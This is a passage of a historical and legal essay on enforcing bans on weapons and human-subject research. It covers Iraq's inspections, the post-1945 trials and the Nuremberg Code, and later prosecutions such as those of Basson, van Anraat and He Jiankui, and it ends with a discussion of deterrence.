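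In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and handed over crates of documents that it claimed Kamel had hidden on a farm. Inspectors had forced the first admission from Iraq five weeks before he fled, so Coe and Vaynman give them too little credit when they write that the hidden work came to light only because of this chance defection. But without Kamel, the inspectors might never have learned about the weapons themselves.

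Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. Iraq had in fact secretly destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could no longer prove they were gone. In 1996 UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam, the main plant for making biological agents.

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and inspectors from a successor body did not arrive until November 2002. After the invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team, searched the country with more access than any previous inspectors had been given. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of its findings, Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but intended to resume them once sanctions ended. The group found no formal plan to resume them. It did find that Iraq's intelligence service had kept small secret laboratories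 to study poisons, mainly for assassinations, so even this combination of inspections and sanctions had missed some research.

### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors with little to hide

Drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam blocked inspections because he feared they would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA was supporting his domestic opponents, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people planning a coup.

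The sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the ones Saddam relied on for his safety. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also guarded him. Inspectors who understood how it worked might learn how to get past his bodyguards. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

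The recordings and the pattern of refusals are good evidence that this fear was real, particularly after 1996. A simpler explanation for much of the earlier obstruction is that Iraq was still hiding a biological programme. The Iraq Survey Group also thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation, but Saddam could have feared both Iran and a coup.

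Iraq also had little reason to expect a reward for complying, which Coe and Vaynman's own model requires. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. If the United States was going to keep the sanctions whatever Iraq did, complete openness would have increased the risk to Saddam and gained him nothing.

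Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off the inspections would have reassured the United States and "the war would have been avoided". The last round of inspections makes this doubtful. In late 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors into the palaces. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no active programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States still invaded in March 2003. A few months of access could not prove that Iraq would never restart such programmes, but American leaders had also come to want a change of government for its own sake.

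### What separated the cases

| Case | Occupation | Length of enforcement | Unity among the victors | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1919 | Part of the west | About seven years | Britain and France disagreed | Soviet bases |
| Germany after 1945 | Whole country | Ten years in the west, weakening over time | Broke down within about two years | None for secret work at home, but jobs abroad |
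| Japan after 1945 | Whole country | Nearly seven years | The United States dominated | None known |
| Iraq after 1991 | None | About eight years, with a gap from 1998 to 2002 | Security Council increasingly divided | Some smuggling |

Occupation was evidently not needed to stop the weapons programmes, and it mattered more for proving that they had stopped. Iraq ended its major programmes under sanctions and intermittent inspection, but the victors did not know this until they occupied the country.

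Outside help seems to explain much of the difference between Iraq and 1920s Germany. Both governments hid weapons from inspectors, but only Germany had a large neighbour, the Soviet Union, willing to provide airfields and testing grounds. The Soviet Union was also an outcast in 1922 and gained from helping Germany. Sanctions kept Iraq isolated and severely harmed its civilians.

Disagreement among the victors weakened every ban except perhaps the one on Japan, where a single power made most of the decisions. This disagreement did not always lead to cheating. After 1945 the former allies competed for German scientists and then for German loyalty, which gave each a reason to lift restrictions. All the formal bans on research in Germany and Japan ended because the victors' interests changed, rather than because inspectors had established that the research was now safe.

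These cases avoid the selection problem because the countries did not choose to accept the bans. But defeat also destroyed factories, emptied treasuries and, in 1945, replaced whole governments. There are too few cases to separate the effects of those changes from the effect of a research ban.

Equal powers would find it hard to copy even the bans that clearly worked. Inspections can expose military secrets, but this transparency–security trade-off hardly arises in an occupied country. The country can no longer defend itself, and its occupiers learn little more of military value by entering a laboratory. A rival with its own army still has secrets to protect and can refuse inspections, as Saddam Hussein did for years even after a heavy defeat. Military courts could imprison a German physicist for breaking Law No. 25, but equal powers would not let each other's courts try their scientists.

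The victors also exempted themselves. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on atomic bombs while they forbade applied nuclear physics in Germany. A ban between equals would have to cover both sides, and each would have to give up research it valued. The Treaty of Versailles presented German disarmament as a first step towards limits on every country's arms. Those general limits never came, and when Hitler took Germany out of the disarmament talks in 1933, he could cite the unequal treatment as justification.

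## The trials after 1945 and what they changed in research

The Allies could try German scientists after 1945 because they had the scientists in custody and no German government could object. Between 1946 and 1949, Allied courts tried doctors who had experimented on prisoners, a merchant who sold poison gas to the SS, the directors of a giant chemical company, and members of Japan's germ warfare units. Allied governments also protected or hired other people with similar records.

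### The Doctors' Trial

Twenty doctors and three officials went on trial before three American judges in Nuremberg in December 1946. The court applied Control Council Law No. 10, the Allied statute on war crimes. A separate law, No. 25, restricted German research. According to Military Tribunal I's *Judgment* (1947), the judges heard 85 witnesses and received 1,471 documents over 139 days.

The indictment charged all the defendants with conspiracy, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It also charged ten with belonging to the SS, which the International Military Tribunal had declared a criminal organisation at the trial of the surviving Nazi leaders. Most of the charges concerned experiments on concentration camp prisoners. At Dachau, doctors shut prisoners in a low-pressure chamber to find the greatest altitude an airman could survive, and witnesses estimated that 70 or 80 died. Doctors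 there also kept other prisoners in ice water for up to three hours. At Ravensbrück, doctors infected wounds with bacteria and forced wood shavings and ground glass into them to test a drug. At Buchenwald, doctors infected prisoners with typhus only to keep the germs alive.

The judges found that every experiment in the record had used people who did not consent. *The Nuremberg Trials and Their Legacy for the Rights of Patients* (Weindling, 2015) puts the number of victims of forced research under the Nazis at 15,500 or more.

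Defence lawyers argued that the state had ordered the experiments to save soldiers and airmen, and that its good came before the individual's. They also cited research on prisoners in Allied countries, especially American malaria experiments. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) describes how this comparison caught the prosecution unprepared. The prosecution's first witness on medical ethics, the German psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand, agreed that the American experiments were wrong, because prisoners could not truly volunteer. The prosecution then relied on Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist, who testified that the prisoners had volunteered freely. Under cross-examination, Ivy admitted that the United States had no written rules for such research before December 1946, and that the American Medical Association had adopted its rules because of the trial.

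Under Law No. 10, superior orders could reduce a sentence but not excuse a crime. In August 1947 the judges convicted sixteen defendants and acquitted seven. They sentenced seven to death, five to life in prison and four to terms of ten to twenty years. They convicted one of the sixteen, Helmut Poppendick, only of belonging to the SS.

The judges had dropped conspiracy as a separate crime because the law they were applying did not define it. The prosecution therefore had to connect each defendant to an experiment or killing that had actually happened. It could not do this for Adolf Pokorny, a doctor who had written to the SS leader Heinrich Himmler in 1941 to suggest secretly sterilising three million Soviet prisoners with a plant extract. Pokorny claimed he had known the extract would not work and had meant to distract Himmler from methods that would. The judges did not believe him, but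 they acquitted him "in spite of" his defence because they found no evidence that anyone had tested his proposal on people.

Kurt Blome's case came closest to testing whether weapons research was a crime. Blome ran an institute for biological warfare research near Poznań, in occupied Poland. An army doctor, Walter Schreiber, had testified that Blome visited him in March 1945 after fleeing the Soviet advance, afraid that the Russians would discover the institute's preparations for experiments on human beings. The judges accepted that Blome might well have been preparing such experiments, but found no proof that he had carried any out. They acquitted him on this and all other charges, and nowhere treated the germ warfare work as an offence in itself.

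Prosecutors would have struggled to find a law against developing germ weapons, since the Geneva Protocol banned only their use. The International Military Tribunal took a similar view of arms in general when it acquitted the banker Hjalmar Schacht in 1946, holding that rearmament "of itself is not criminal" unless it formed part of a plan for aggressive war.

### Suppliers and industrialists

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide made of prussic acid, to the German army and the SS. The gas killed the lice that spread typhus, but the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying the gas knowing that the SS would use it to kill people.

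Tesch's lawyer argued that selling a product with legitimate uses could not be a war crime. *The Zyklon B Case*, the UN War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, shows that the court's legal adviser instead told its members they had to be sure of three facts: the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, Tesch's firm had supplied it, and the accused had known its purpose. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, who were both hanged, and acquitted Drosihn, who had no say over sales.

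The evidence that the accused knew the gas was being used to kill people was rather thin for a capital case. A former bookkeeper said he had seen a report in which Tesch described advising army officers to kill Jews with the gas, but he had burned his own note of it. Two stenographers partly supported his account. Nobody testified that Weinbacher had known, and the prosecution asked the court to infer it from his position and from deliveries to Auschwitz that reached almost two tons a month in early 1944. His lawyer replied that killing people took so much less gas than killing insects that the accused would not have noticed the difference. The court did not explain its verdict. The commission took the case to mean that any civilian who helps others break the laws of war is also liable as a war criminal.

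The directors of I.G. Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, fared better. An American court in Nuremberg tried 23 of them in 1947 and 1948 and convicted 13, for plundering factories in occupied countries or for using slave labour. The longest sentence was eight years. I.G. Farben owned a large share of Degesch, the company that controlled Zyklon B, and some of the defendants sat on Degesch's board. The judges acquitted them on the Zyklon B charge because they were not convinced that these men knew how the SS was using the gas.

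The prosecution also accused the company of testing drugs and vaccines on prisoners without their consent. Much of this charge depended on how to translate *Versuch*, a word in the doctors' reports to the company that can mean either "experiment" or "test". The judges held that where the evidence allowed two reasonable readings, they had to choose the innocent one. Weindling says this effectively reversed the position taken in the Doctors' Trial. That seems too strong, because the judges were deciding what the directors had known and did not reject the need for consent. But the verdict let a company escape blame by calling its experiments clinical tests.

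The I.G. Farben case is also good evidence that the courts were not punishing weapons research. The company's chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the 1930s. Otto Ambros, a director, managed the wartime production of tabun, which was far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. The court sentenced him to eight years in prison for his part in using slave labour at the company's Auschwitz factory, but did not punish him for the nerve agents.

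### Khabarovsk

In December 1949 a Soviet military court in Khabarovsk, in the Far East, tried twelve Japanese prisoners of war for making and using bacteriological weapons. The most senior was General Otozō Yamada, the last commander of the Japanese army in Manchuria. Witnesses described Unit 731, a secret establishment near Harbin that infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases and dropped infected fleas on Chinese towns. One defendant, a former division head, testified that at least 600 prisoners had died there each year. The court convicted all twelve within a week and sentenced them to between two and 25 years in labour camps. It could not impose the death penalty, which the Soviet Union had temporarily abolished.

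These charges came closer than any at Nuremberg to making weapons work itself a crime, because they covered manufacture and preparation as well as attacks. But the court applied a 1943 Soviet decree against atrocities on civilians and prisoners, and much of the testimony was about people who had died. The Soviet Union had its own biological weapons programme, so it did not want to establish that such research was criminal.

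Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda. The defendants all confessed, and nobody expected a Soviet military court to acquit them. Although the proceedings were unfair, American files released decades later and statements by former members of the unit confirmed the main story.

| Trial | Court | Tried | Convicted | Heaviest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B, 1946 | British | 3 | 2 | Death |
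| Doctors' Trial, 1946–47 | American | 23 | 16 | Death |
| I.G. Farben, 1947–48 | American | 23 | 13 | 8 years |
| Khabarovsk, 1949 | Soviet | 12 | 12 | 25 years |

### Specialists the victors protected

Shirō Ishii, the founder of Unit 731, escaped to Japan with most of his senior staff before Soviet troops reached Harbin. American investigators began to question the unit's scientists in the autumn of 1945, and for more than a year the Japanese concealed their experiments on people. In early 1947 the Soviet Union asked to interrogate Ishii, which made the matter more urgent for American officials.

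That May, American headquarters in Tokyo reported that Ishii would describe everything in return for written immunity for himself, his superiors and his subordinates. An interdepartmental committee concluded that summer that the data mattered far more to national security than a prosecution would. The State Department was uneasy about a written promise, partly because it might later embarrass the United States. The investigators instead assured the Japanese that the information would stay in intelligence channels and not be used in the war crimes trials, and no American court tried Ishii.

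In December 1947, Edwin Hill, a scientist from Camp Detrick, the main American germ warfare centre, reported on the Japanese research the United States had obtained. The United States had paid 250,000 yen for it, a "mere pittance", Hill wrote, compared with what the research had cost Japan. He said American laboratories could not have obtained such information themselves because of "scruples attached to human experimentation". It is unclear how much the American programme gained from the material.

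Another Japanese case shows that American prosecutors did not generally excuse such experiments. In 1948 an American court in Yokohama convicted 23 people over the deaths of American airmen whom surgeons had vivisected at Kyushu University. It sentenced five to death, but none were executed. The Americans may have prosecuted this case because the victims were American, while Unit 731's were mostly Chinese, or because the surgeons had no large body of data to trade.

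The victors also competed for German specialists. Under a programme called Paperclip, the United States brought in about 1,600 of them between 1945 and 1959. President Harry Truman had excluded committed Nazis, so officials rewrote some of their files. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 specialists to its own territory in a single operation. As the war ended, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had his team hide tons of technical papers in a mine to use in bargaining. Thousands of slave labourers had died at the complex that built his rockets.

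American germ warfare specialists questioned Blome within a few months of his acquittal. In 1951 the army's Chemical Corps gave him a contract to work in the United States, but the American consulate in Frankfurt refused him a visa because of his past. He worked instead as a doctor at Camp King, an American army interrogation centre in Germany. Schreiber, whose testimony the prosecution had used against Blome, went to Texas in 1951 to work for the US Air Force. He left for Argentina the next year, after newspapers reported his connection to the camp experiments.

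Useful knowledge did not always protect scientists from prosecution. Several of the accused in the Doctors' Trial, including Hermann Becker-Freyseng, had been writing up their wartime research for the American air force when investigators arrested them. But the bargains showed that a scientist's knowledge could save him if a powerful government wanted it and feared that a rival would get it first. The threat of punishment was therefore weakest for some of the people whose work was most dangerous. A scientist could also improve his position by keeping good records of his crimes, because he could use the records to bargain.

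### Retroactive law and victors' justice

Critics have long objected that the victors tried people under laws written after the fact. Klokeid (2024), in *The Enduring and Controversial Legacy of the Nuremberg Trials*, explains this objection to the trial of the Nazi leaders: the Allied charter of 1945 created "crimes against peace" without clearly defining them, and German law had probably allowed much of what the defendants did. The tribunal replied that the ban on retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that it would be more unjust to free people who had knowingly attacked neighbouring countries than to punish them.

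The objection is much weaker in the doctors' case. Murder and assault were crimes in Germany and everywhere else, and the Hague Convention of 1907 required occupying armies to respect the lives of civilians. The German interior ministry had also issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent for medical experiments, long before Ivy's association adopted any rules, though German doctors may not have regarded those guidelines as binding. The Nuremberg judges wrote new principles for research, but they did not need those principles to find that the defendants had tortured and killed people.

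Critics also call the trials victors' justice. The judges and prosecutors came from the winning side, and the courts did not examine its crimes. Soviet prosecutors tried to blame Germany for the massacre of Polish officers at Katyn, which Soviet forces had committed. In the Doctors' Trial, American judges had to decide whether American prison experiments resembled those of the accused.

Defenders of the trials can point to the acquittals, since judges who only wanted revenge would hardly have freed Pokorny after reading his letter. They also argue that a murderer is no less guilty because another murderer escaped. This is a good defense of the convictions, but it doesn't show that the trials deterred anyone. A researcher who saw that courts tried only the losing side, and not all of the losing side, had little reason to fear prosecution as long as his own government stayed in power.

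### The Nuremberg Code

In their judgment, the American judges also listed ten principles for experiments on people. Writers began to call these the Nuremberg Code in the 1960s. The first principle makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Subjects must be free from force and deceit, and researchers must tell them the purpose, methods and risks of the experiment. The ninth lets a subject end the experiment if continuing seems physically or mentally impossible, and the tenth requires the scientist to stop if injury or death becomes likely.

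The other principles concern how scientists design and run experiments. An experiment must promise results useful to society that no other method could provide, and it should build on animal studies. The researchers must be qualified, avoid unnecessary suffering, and keep the risk in proportion to the importance of the problem. They may not begin if they expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the doctors are also subjects.

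Much of the wording came from Ivy and from Leo Alexander, an American neurologist who advised the prosecution. Shuster credits the judges with adding the subject's right to withdraw. Ivy testified that an ethics committee had approved the malaria experiments in an Illinois prison. The historian Jon Harkness has accused him of misleading the court, because the committee had never met. Weindling partly defends Ivy, on the grounds that Ivy had written to the members individually.

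The judges wanted the principles of the Nuremberg Code to apply beyond the Nazi camps, according to *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996). But they had no authority over researchers elsewhere, and they acknowledged that a court could consider only the legal requirements. No country had adopted the whole code as law by 1997, Shuster wrote, although the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 includes the code's requirement of consent to medical experiments.

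### Whether American researchers ignored it

The usual view is that American doctors ignored the code for about twenty years. They saw the defendants as Nazis rather than as colleagues, and believed their own consciences and the Hippocratic tradition were enough. According to the physician and legal scholar Jay Katz, they considered it "a good code for barbarians". The code's strict consent requirement also seemed to prohibit research on children, who cannot legally consent.

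Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, accepts this account of the profession but argues that national security officials took the code much more seriously. He had worked for ACHRE, the committee that President Bill Clinton appointed to investigate government radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. The committee obtained thousands of pages of secret files. In the best-known experiments, doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn what level of exposure was safe for people who worked with it.

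The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb programme in 1947, had to decide what to do about those injections. In April its general manager wrote that researchers must inform patients and obtain their agreement, and that two doctors must certify this in writing. In November he required each patient's "complete and informed consent in writing". The judgment came the same year, but ACHRE's staff found no document linking the letters to the trial. The surviving papers show officials worrying about lawsuits and bad publicity. The commission's medical and public relations staff recommended keeping a paper on the injections secret.

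The link is clearer in 1950, when military planners wanted to know how much radiation the crew of a nuclear-powered aircraft could tolerate. Robert Stone, the doctor who had received the letter of November 1947, proposed experiments on people. When a joint panel discussed using prisoners, Shields Warren, the commission's head of medicine, objected that the country had recently finished "trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". The army also opposed the proposal, while the navy supported it.

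Pentagon officials argued about human experiments for two more years. In October 1952 one of the department's lawyers, Stephen Jackson, advised that it would have to adopt the Nuremberg principles in full because they already had international legal standing. An assistant secretary, Anna Rosenberg, added that consent should be in writing. On 26 February 1953 the new defence secretary, Charles Wilson, approved a memorandum that made those principles the department's policy.

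The Wilson memorandum is the strongest evidence for Moreno's argument, but it did little to restrict weapons work. It described human experiments as the only realistic way to develop defences against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. Wilson's department therefore adopted the code as a condition for going ahead with such experiments. The memorandum was also top secret, so many of the researchers it was meant to govern never saw it. Similarly, in 1951 staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had only a vague idea of the Atomic Energy Commission's rules.

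The army went on to give soldiers LSD without telling them what it was. One of them, James Stanley, sued. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four, because soldiers cannot sue over injuries connected with their service. ACHRE notes that all four dissenting justices cited the Nuremberg Code.

Harvard Medical School rejected the code more openly. In 1961 its administrators noticed that the army's research contracts now included a clause based on the code. An assistant dean objected that it had been a response to Nazi atrocities and did not necessarily suit American research. Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia, helped draft a looser statement that relied more on the doctor's sense of responsibility, and the army agreed to use it instead.

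Moreno disproves the claim that no American in authority took notice of the code. His evidence also shows how easily an official policy can fail to reach the laboratory. He argues that the code's principle of consent spread gradually, from prisoners to healthy volunteers and then to patients who might benefit from an experiment. That description is fair, but the principle may have spread for reasons other than the code.

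### Scandals, grants and review boards

In 1962 Congress required consent for trials of experimental drugs, with broad exceptions, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The next year two doctors injected live cancer cells into elderly patients at a Brooklyn hospital without telling them what the cells were. The Public Health Service had helped pay for the work, and lawyers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, began to worry about who was responsible.

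On 8 February 1966 the Public Health Service announced that institutions receiving its grants would need a committee to review each experiment on people. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights, the risks and the way researchers would obtain consent. Four months later Beecher published *Ethics and Clinical Research*, which described 22 studies he considered unethical, many from leading institutions. The article made the problem much harder for doctors to deny. It came too late to have caused the February policy, but Beecher had made the same criticisms publicly in 1965. He nevertheless thought a conscientious researcher protected patients better than a consent form did.

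The new rules did not stop one of the worst studies, which the Public Health Service was running itself. Since 1932 its doctors had observed about 400 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what they had. They continued after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, and after the agency extended its review requirements to its own research in 1967. The study ended only after a newspaper story exposed it in July 1972.

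Congress held hearings the next year. In May 1974 the health department turned its policy into binding regulations, and in July the National Research Act required institutions seeking the department's research grants to have review boards. The act also set up a national commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 explained the principles behind the rules. Other federal agencies later adopted common regulations.

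Fear of prison explains little of this change. Prosecutors did not charge anyone over the plutonium injections or Tuskegee. New York disciplined Chester Southam, one of the doctors in the cancer cell experiment, but his colleagues then elected him president of the American Association for Cancer Research. Even the doctors imprisoned at Nuremberg were free by 1955. Officials did fear embarrassment and lawsuits, and this fear sometimes led them to require consent and sometimes to hide what they were doing.

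The written standard mattered more, because it gave Jackson, and later the dissenting judges, something definite to cite. It can't have been enough, since Harvard persuaded the army to drop it from its contracts. The rules of the 1970s might also have been much the same without it. Weindling finds only a "thin thread of evidence" linking the code to the World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki, which influenced later rules.

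The best-supported explanation is that scandals made politicians and officials act, and government money gave them a means of enforcement. A university that depended on federal grants could not easily ignore a rule if breaking it meant losing them. A committee also had to approve the work before it began, so the government did not have to catch researchers after the harm was done. These controls worked less well where researchers did not need outside money or could work in secret.

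The review boards protect the people in an experiment and do not decide which topics scientists may study. Under federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. A board can therefore stop a doctor from infecting people without their consent, but it has no power over the doctor's work to make the germ more contagious if no human subjects take part.

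## Prosecuting scientists and suppliers since 1972, and proposals to prosecute AI developers

After 1945 the Allies could try scientists because they had defeated the countries that employed them. Since governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972, prosecutors have mostly had to use ordinary national courts, charge crimes already in national law, and pursue whichever suspects they could reach.

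### Wouter Basson

Wouter Basson, a cardiologist and army officer, ran Project Coast, the secret chemical and biological programme of apartheid South Africa. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (Gould, 2006) describes its aims as new irritating and incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for troops in Angola. Gould says the programme ended in 1993, while other accounts say 1995. The apartheid government was giving up power in those years, and nobody had yet charged Basson.

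Basson's trial began in 1999 on 67 counts, including murder, fraud and drug offences, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *S v Basson* (2005). Prosecutors alleged that he gave covert army units the poisons they used to kill captured members of SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement, and that soldiers dropped the bodies into the sea from aircraft. They also alleged that he helped supply cholera bacteria for the water of a refugee camp.

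The judge threw out six conspiracy counts before hearing any evidence, because the planned murders would have taken place outside South Africa. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson of all the other charges. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2005 that the judge had been wrong to dismiss the conspiracy counts, so prosecutors could have brought them again. They decided not to because the trial court had already rejected the evidence for those charges, according to the International Crimes Database's *The State v. Wouter Basson*.

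Basson maintained that Project Coast was purely defensive. The Constitutional Court noted that the case did not involve "an examination of the lawfulness" of the programme. South Africa belonged to the BWC throughout, but no court decided whether developing the weapons was a crime.

The body that licenses South African doctors has come closer to punishing Basson. It found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013, but he challenged the panel for bias and won. In 2026 the High Court refused his request to end the proceedings. Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026) reports that Basson, now 75, still has a thriving practice in Cape Town. He could lose his licence over four charges, which include putting an incapacitating gas into thousands of mortar rounds. According to Medical Brief's *Court denies ‘Dr Death’s’ plea to halt HPCSA proceedings*, he says he was a soldier acting on orders and had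 no patients in the matter.

Other governments worried about where Basson might take his knowledge. He had visited Libya, and in 1995 Nelson Mandela's government rehired him as a military doctor, partly to keep watch on him. Rehiring him may have done more than the trial to keep his expertise from spreading.

### Frans van Anraat

Frans van Anraat was a Dutch trader who bought thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq between 1984 and 1988. Iraq used the gas against Iranians and Kurds. Dutch prosecutors charged him with complicity in genocide and war crimes, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

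The courts acquitted van Anraat of the genocide charge. Under Dutch law an accomplice must at least knowingly accept a reasonable chance of the crime, and the evidence did not show that he had accepted a chance that Iraq meant to destroy the Kurds as a group. Complicity in war crimes was easier to prove. The appeal court found that he knew his chemical went into mustard gas and that Iraq was already using the gas in a long war. It also held that an accomplice's help does not have to be indispensable, as long as it makes the crime easier.

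Van Anraat could therefore not avoid conviction by arguing that Iraq would have found another supplier, an argument the trial judge had rejected in 2005, as Dawn reported. The Dutch Supreme Court inferred intent partly because he had kept supplying Iraq after the attack on Halabja, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). His sentence rose from 15 years to 17 on appeal, and the Supreme Court then cut it by six months because the case had taken so long.

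Van Anraat also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the law had been unclear when he sold thiodiglycol to Iraq. The court replied that there had been nothing unclear about "the criminal nature of the use of mustard gas", in a passage reproduced by NJCM, a Dutch association of human rights lawyers. That reply concerned the use of the gas, but selling thiodiglycol is not a war crime in itself, and the case against van Anraat depended on what Iraq did with the chemical.

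It also depended on luck, because he might never have stood trial without the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Italian police arrested him in 1989 at the request of the United States, but he got out of custody and fled to Iraq, where he lived until the invasion. By the time he was tried, war and UN inspections had long since ended the Iraqi programme, so the conviction could only serve as a warning to other traders.

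### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s and took home designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. Khan went on to build Pakistan's enrichment plant and then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using suppliers in several countries. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him a day later.

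| Person | Part in the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan, Pakistan | Led it | Pardon in 2004, house arrest until 2009 |
| B. S. A. Tahir, Malaysia | Arranged payments and the manufacture of parts | Detention without trial, 2004–2008 |
| Gerhard Wisser, South Africa | Helped to build equipment for Libya | Guilty plea and suspended sentence, 2007 |
| Gotthard Lerch, Germany | Helped to equip Libya's plant | Five and a half years, 2008 |
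| Urs and Marco Tinner, Switzerland | Supplied centrifuge parts | 50 and 41 months, 2012 |

Lerch and the Tinners did not go back to prison after their verdicts because they had already spent so long in custody. Most of the convictions were for breaking laws on exports or war materials. Prosecutors were also short of evidence, partly because governments withheld or destroyed it. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan in person. The Tinners had secretly worked with the CIA, and in 2007 the Swiss government shredded many of the files in their case, some of which contained bomb designs.

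The network had collapsed by then, because intelligence agencies had penetrated it and Libya had handed over its equipment and records, although Iran and North Korea kept what they had bought.

In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every state, including those outside the weapons treaties. Each state must make it a crime for non-state actors to "manufacture, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to attempt, assist or finance any of these acts. States must also secure dangerous materials and control exports. The export requirement closed a legal gap, since some of Khan's suppliers had worked in countries with weak export laws.

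The resolution omits research, as the BWC does. It also defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the duty to criminalise does not cover a government's own weapons scientists. Khan is hard to classify because he ran a state laboratory, but Pakistan insisted that he had sold its technology on his own account. A UN committee collects reports on what each country has done, but it cannot penalise those that have done little.

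### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade doctors to implant edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and it gave his colleagues lighter sentences.

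China had no specific criminal law against implanting gene-edited embryos until March 2021, when it made this punishable by up to seven years in prison. The law still allows scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research on gene editing.

Nobody has credibly announced another edited baby since He's arrest, apart from a third child from his own experiment. Fear of prison may have deterred others, but so may the condemnation He received from scientists around the world and the risk that the technique will cause unintended mutations. In June 2019, when He was already under investigation, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos. The Russian health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead. The ministry's refusal probably mattered more than what had happened to He.

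### How much the threat of punishment deters

*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), by the political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, is the best-known statistical study of deterrence by an international court. It examines how many civilians governments and rebel groups deliberately killed in countries with a history of civil war, comparing countries that had joined the court with those that had not and allowing for other differences between them. Governments that had joined killed fewer civilians, and killings also tended to fall as the court became more active. Among rebels, the effect appeared mainly in groups that wanted recognition from foreign governments or the public.

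Jo and Simmons distinguish fear of a trial from fear of the wider consequences of being branded a criminal, such as losing aid or support. The result for rebels suggests the second fear matters, because few rebel leaders had much reason to expect a trial.

Selection might explain Jo and Simmons's finding, an objection also raised against Simmons's earlier work on treaties. A government that expects to massacre civilians has good reason to stay out of the court, so the court's members might have killed fewer people even without joining. Kate Cronin-Furman argued in 2013 that leaders who order atrocities face too small a chance of trial to be deterred, though commanders who merely tolerate crimes might be. The court has convicted fewer than a dozen people of atrocities since it opened in 2002. Even if Jo and Simmons are right, their finding may not apply to forbidden research, which is much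 harder to detect than massacres.

Studies of ordinary crime support Cronin-Furman's emphasis on probability. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that a higher chance of being caught deters people, but that making long sentences longer adds little deterrence.

An invented example shows why. A 1% chance of twenty years in prison and a 20% chance of one year both average 0.2 years. But suppose a scientist gives each further year 10% less weight than the year before, so that twenty years weigh about as much as 8.8 immediate ones, and that arrest would also ruin his career, which he minds as much as three years in prison. The unlikely long sentence then counts as 0.12 years and the likely short one as 0.8, nearly seven times as much. Making the sentence twenty times as long only about triples his loss if caught, while making arrest twenty times as likely multiplies his expected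 loss by twenty.

A scientist who works for his own government has almost no chance of being arrested. Its police will not arrest him, and many countries, including Russia, refuse to extradite their citizens. Basson and van Anraat stood trial only after the governments they had served had fallen. Scientists can seldom foresee such a collapse, and they have little reason to try while their government looks secure.

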